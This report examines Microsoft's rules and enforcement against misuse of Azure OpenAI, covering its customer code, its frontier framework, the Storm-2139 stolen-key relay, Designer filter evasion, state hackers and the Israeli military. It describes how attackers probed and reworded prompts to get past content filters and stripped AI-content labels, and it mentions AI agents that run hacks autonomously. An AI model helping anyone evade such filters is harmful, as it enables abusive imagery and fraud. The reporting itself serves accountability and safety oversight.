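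Microsoft also added several narrower bans. Customers may not remove the marks that identify AI-generated content, or imitate a politician's voice or image, even with the politician's consent. They also may not build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, or use profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The last two bans closely resemble prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, and Microsoft wrote that it had designed the new code to align better with such laws.

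One addition to the code lets customers produce otherwise prohibited content to build and evaluate safety systems. It also lets them test Microsoft's generative AI services within its rules on penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). This gives outside testers some freedom to probe the filters, though abuse monitoring may still flag their accounts.

Microsoft was still using the enterprise code in 2026. In June it added to its contract terms that the code also covers models on its platform that it neither provides nor sells directly. The code may therefore apply to more models than abuse monitoring does, since Microsoft's documentation on monitoring concerns the models it sells directly. Microsoft also edited its separate terms on responsible use of AI services in May, July, August and November 2026. It described most of these edits as clarifications, while the May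 edit extended the terms to the use of automated classifiers. None of the entries in the log of changes to the contract terms mentions a version 3.0 of the code, but Microsoft could have revised the code without recording it there.

### Rules for Microsoft's own models

The customer code governs what people do with a model after its release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers whether Microsoft should release the model in the first place. The framework grew out of voluntary commitments that 16 companies made in May 2024. Microsoft tests whether its most advanced models can help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks. It also tests whether they can complete expert-level tasks autonomously. It then rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical.

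If a model's risk is rated high or critical, Microsoft must reduce it to medium or low before release. Its options include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse and releasing the model first to a small group of trusted users. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if these measures aren't enough. This commitment on severe misuse is firmer than any in the 2023 policy, but Microsoft still didn't explain how it would withdraw a model already in use.

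The framework has little bearing on everyday misuse. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the February update, gives only a medium rating to a model that helps an unskilled person with simple phishing by automating part of the work, so Microsoft can release such a model under its ordinary responsible AI programme. The update added two risks, loss of human control over a model and harmful manipulation of people, but Microsoft was still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Microsoft also promised to investigate serious incidents and report to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate".

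Microsoft wrote in the update that the framework governs "first party" development, meaning its own models. It also applies when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes another company's model, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. It normally wouldn't cover an OpenAI model that Microsoft only hosts, so it doesn't determine which OpenAI models Azure customers can use.

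In September 2026 Microsoft published the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, Microsoft AI's draft rules for how the company's in-house models should behave. Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the draft runs to 37 pages and that Microsoft wants it to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Unlike the customer code, it places no duties on Azure OpenAI customers, and it doesn't cover the OpenAI models they use.

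## What the recorded misuse cases show

The best-documented misuse of Azure OpenAI involved accounts that Microsoft had almost certainly vetted. In late July 2024, around the time it stopped vetting every new customer, Microsoft found people using customers' API keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. Its investigators concluded that the keys were stolen.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft calls the group behind the thefts Storm-2139. Most of the public detail comes from Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, so the account below is Microsoft's allegation, not a court's finding.

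The scheme used two pieces of software. One gave users a page where they could type prompts instead of writing code. The other ran on a relay server, which passed each request to Azure OpenAI with a stolen key attached and sent back the image. The software also helped users learn which prompts the content filter rejected, and it could remove the hidden label that marks an image as AI-generated. Users made thousands of harmful images this way with OpenAI's DALL-E model, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

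Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users. Three of the users Microsoft sued had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, so they seem to have wanted free access rather than forbidden images.

Microsoft wrote in the same announcement that the group had scraped exposed credentials from public sources, but in the complaint it said it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys. Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run programs to find them. Thieves can also take keys in a data breach.

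Vetting couldn't have prevented any of this. It shows Microsoft that a company is genuine and has a legitimate use in mind, but after that the service identifies the company by its key, a string of 52 random characters, no matter who sends it. A thief who has the key also gets the company's approval and any looser filter settings it has. If Microsoft suspends the account, the company loses its service while the thief switches to another key.

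Microsoft offers a safer method than keys, in which a program signs in through its identity service, Entra ID. It advises customers to use this method for finished products. But according to the complaint, keys were the default for most Azure services, so customers who accepted the default depended on their key never leaking.

Microsoft gave no date for the first theft, so it is hard to judge how quickly it caught the group. It also didn't say whether it discovered the abuse through its own monitoring or through a customer's complaint about an unexpected bill. Thousands of harmful images is a lot for filters and monitoring to miss, though it was probably a tiny share of what DALL-E produced on Azure.

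In the complaint, Microsoft told the court in February 2025 that Azure OpenAI stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, about two months after that figure disappeared from its privacy page. This supports the forum moderators who kept repeating the figure. But the same passage omits the AI review that Microsoft had introduced in November, so its lawyers may have copied an old description.

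After discovering the thefts, Microsoft revoked the group's access, added countermeasures and strengthened its safeguards, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft didn't specify the changes. It sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024, almost five months after the discovery, and a judge let it seize a website the group relied on. The case became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

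The seizure led to more evidence, as members blamed one another online and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users and thefts from Azure that might total millions. Microsoft published a picture of the email without vouching for the figures.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people it said were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. In March it referred the matter to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol, according to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*.

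The referrals may not have led to arrests or convictions. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of its cases up to June 2026, mentions the seizure but no arrest or judgment. It does list such outcomes for other cases, such as arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences in Egypt over another. The court is known to have issued only a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. Judges grant these early in a case, when the plaintiff seems likely to win, and neither order settles whether the four people did what Microsoft alleges.

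Microsoft says it cut off the group's revenue. The seizure alarmed the members, but it may not have ended the practice, since the complaint describes versions of the relay built for Google's cloud and other companies' AI services. After the case, Microsoft mostly advised customers to change keys regularly, set alerts for unusual activity and adopt stronger sign-in methods. The advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the defence to companies that may not know they have leaked a key.

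### The Designer images and Shane Jones's warnings

Microsoft itself ran Designer, a free image generator that used DALL-E 3, so it couldn't blame a careless customer for the tool's misuse. In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. The technology news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members recommended Designer to one another.

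Microsoft's prompt filter stopped obvious requests, but members of the group got around it by rewording them. Journalists noticed this before Microsoft announced any problem. Within days, 404 Media reported that the company had closed the loophole. Microsoft said at the time that it hadn't been able to reproduce the explicit images, so the evidence linking them to Designer is mainly the group's own messages.

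Microsoft had received a warning about the same model weeks earlier. Shane Jones, one of its engineers, was testing DALL-E 3 in his own time in December 2023 when he found what he considered a way past its safeguards. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. Jones then published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, but removed it when Microsoft's legal department told him to. He wrote to US senators in January 2024, and to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board on 6 March.

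That day, the broadcaster CNBC published an interview in which Jones described violent and sexual images that Designer had produced. Two days later, CNBC reported that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had highlighted.

Microsoft and OpenAI maintained that the technique Jones first reported did not bypass their safety filters. They may have been right about that technique, but the filters could still fail without being bypassed. Some of the images Jones showed CNBC came from fairly ordinary prompts, which the filters may not have flagged as harmful.

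Microsoft promised in its 2023 policy to be ready to act on such reports. Jones's warnings suggest that it kept this promise poorly for an employee outside the usual channels. Microsoft took about three months from his first report to block the prompts, but it responded to press coverage with changes within days. The comparison is a little unfair, since Microsoft may have made unpublicised improvements in between.

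### State-linked hackers

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had acted against five government-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models for fairly mundane work, such as researching targets, translating documents, fixing code and drafting phishing messages. Microsoft wrote in its post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, that it had not seen significant attacks using the models it monitored.

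The accounts were with OpenAI, which closed them. Microsoft contributed what its security researchers knew about the groups. The case is therefore good evidence that Microsoft can track foreign hackers and share what it knows with another company, but weak evidence about abuse monitoring in Azure OpenAI. A hacker's request for a translation may look harmless, so investigators are more likely to recognise the group from other traces, such as the servers it uses.

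Neither company disclosed how many accounts were involved or how long the groups had used them, so the speed of the response is unknown. Microsoft adopted principles for such cases, including a promise to notify other AI providers when it detects a state-linked group using their services. This went further than the general language about working with partners in its 2023 policy.

### The Israeli military

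The dispute over the Israeli military was about how it used Microsoft's services and whether Microsoft could know. The military was a large, paying customer that Microsoft knew well, so the case did not involve stolen keys or false names.

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the AP, the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and search intelligence, which it could check against its own systems for selecting targets. The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call had earlier reported that Microsoft and the military developed closer ties during the war in Gaza.

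Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or its AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices. No Azure for Apartheid, an employee campaign against the contracts, objected that Microsoft could hardly clear the military of something it admitted it couldn't see. The objection is fair if the announcement is read as clearing the military, but Microsoft claimed only that it had found no evidence.

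On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a second review with an outside law firm. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft switched off certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, on the grounds that its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

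Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data, out of respect for privacy. He thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew partly on sources Microsoft could not reach. According to the Guardian, the unit had by then moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre.

Campaigners welcomed the decision but pointed out that most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military would continue. Microsoft said its cybersecurity work for Israel was unaffected.

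Better abuse monitoring probably wouldn't have caught this misuse. A request to transcribe a phone call looks the same whether a court reporter or an intelligence agency sends it, and the monitoring doesn't cover ordinary cloud storage. Microsoft needed evidence of the customer's purpose to enforce its terms, and it had little until journalists supplied it.

### Cases from 2026

Microsoft's more recent cases involve criminals whose AI tools may not be Microsoft's. In January 2026 it seized the infrastructure of RedVDS, a service that rented cheap virtual computers to fraudsters. RedVDS customers used generative AI to pick targets and create impersonation material, and Microsoft linked the service to about $70 million in reported US losses since March 2025. Microsoft didn't name the AI tools, so the case can't be used to judge its filters.

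The same caution applies to ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents plan and carry out a hack with little human involvement. On 25 November 2026 Microsoft named six groups that had added it to their tools, including Salt Typhoon, which US officials blame for breaches of at least nine American telecoms companies. Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft lists Salt Typhoon among ARTEX users*, noted that Microsoft described no Salt Typhoon campaign using it. Microsoft did describe intrusions by another group, Storm-0940, and several of them reached privileged access in under three hours.

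ARTEX has an open-source version, so Microsoft can't suspend ARTEX users as it would an Azure customer. Even if Microsoft monitored Azure OpenAI perfectly, these attackers would still have other tools.

### What Microsoft counts

A handful of cases can't show how often Microsoft's controls work. Regular figures on suspended customers and blocked prompts would help, which is why the UK government suggested publishing them in 2023. Microsoft has since published three annual transparency reports on responsible AI, but their headline figures mostly count its preparations. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) highlights 30 tools for customers, 33 explanatory notes on Microsoft's services and a 99% completion rate for staff training. The 2026 edition has more on misuse, but its summary of the year's work doesn't give the number of suspended customers or blocked prompts.

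| Microsoft's figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features | July 2025 to June 2026 | Checks before release |
| More than 450 reviews of sensitive uses | July 2025 to June 2026 | Checks on high-impact projects |
| More than 100 red-team operations | 2025 | Microsoft's attacks on its own systems |
| 13 incident playbooks | 2025 | Written plans for responding to incidents |
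| Over 11,000 submissions to its security response centre | 2025 | Reports received, not confirmed misuse |

These figures come from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. The playbooks are a real improvement on the vague incident plans in the 2023 policy, but the number of playbooks doesn't show how well they work.

Microsoft publishes enforcement numbers in other areas. In promotional material, it reported blocking $4 billion of fraud in the year to April 2025 and 1.6 million attempts an hour to create fake accounts. Microsoft's *EU Regulation 2021/784 Terrorist Content Regulation (TCR) Transparency Report* also lists monthly reports that the company issues on complaints and content removal in India under that country's rules. So Microsoft can count and publish such figures, at least when a law requires it or the figures make the company look good.

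Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more about misuse of their models than Microsoft does. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, did not assess Microsoft but found that Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the number of appeals it processes and its reports of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also describes individual cases and how it detected them. OpenAI has published regular reports since February 2024, in which it names hacking groups and influence campaigns and counts banned accounts and disrupted operations. In October 2024, it said it had disrupted more than 20 malicious operations that year, ITPro reported.

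The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic and OpenAI run popular chatbots with millions of individual accounts, while one Azure account may serve a bank with thousands of employees. A count of banned Azure customers would probably be much smaller and could mislead readers who compared it with the other companies' figures. Microsoft could avoid this by publishing the share of requests its filters block, or the number of warnings it sends and how many end in suspension.

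Without such figures, the public record is biased in two directions. Suppose a thousand people try to misuse Azure OpenAI and Microsoft stops 999 of them. Blocked prompts and closed accounts don't make the news, so the public hears only about the one person who succeeded, and Microsoft looks worse than it is. If Microsoft instead stops only 500 and never notices 499 of the others, the public still hears about one case, and Microsoft looks better than it is. The number of known cases doesn't show which bias is larger.

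Publicity also depends on who benefits from it. Microsoft chose to sue Storm-2139 and announce the result, and it had good reason to pick a case that showed it as both victim and enforcer. The Designer and Israeli cases were less comfortable for the company, and journalists exposed them because one involved a celebrity and the other a war. Neither Microsoft nor journalists would take much interest in a small fraud committed through an obscure company's chatbot.

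Enforcement counts would correct only part of this. If suspensions doubled in a year, Microsoft might be catching a larger share of abusers or facing twice as many. To tell which, it could have testers misuse the service from accounts unknown to the monitoring team, then publish how many the team caught and how long it took.
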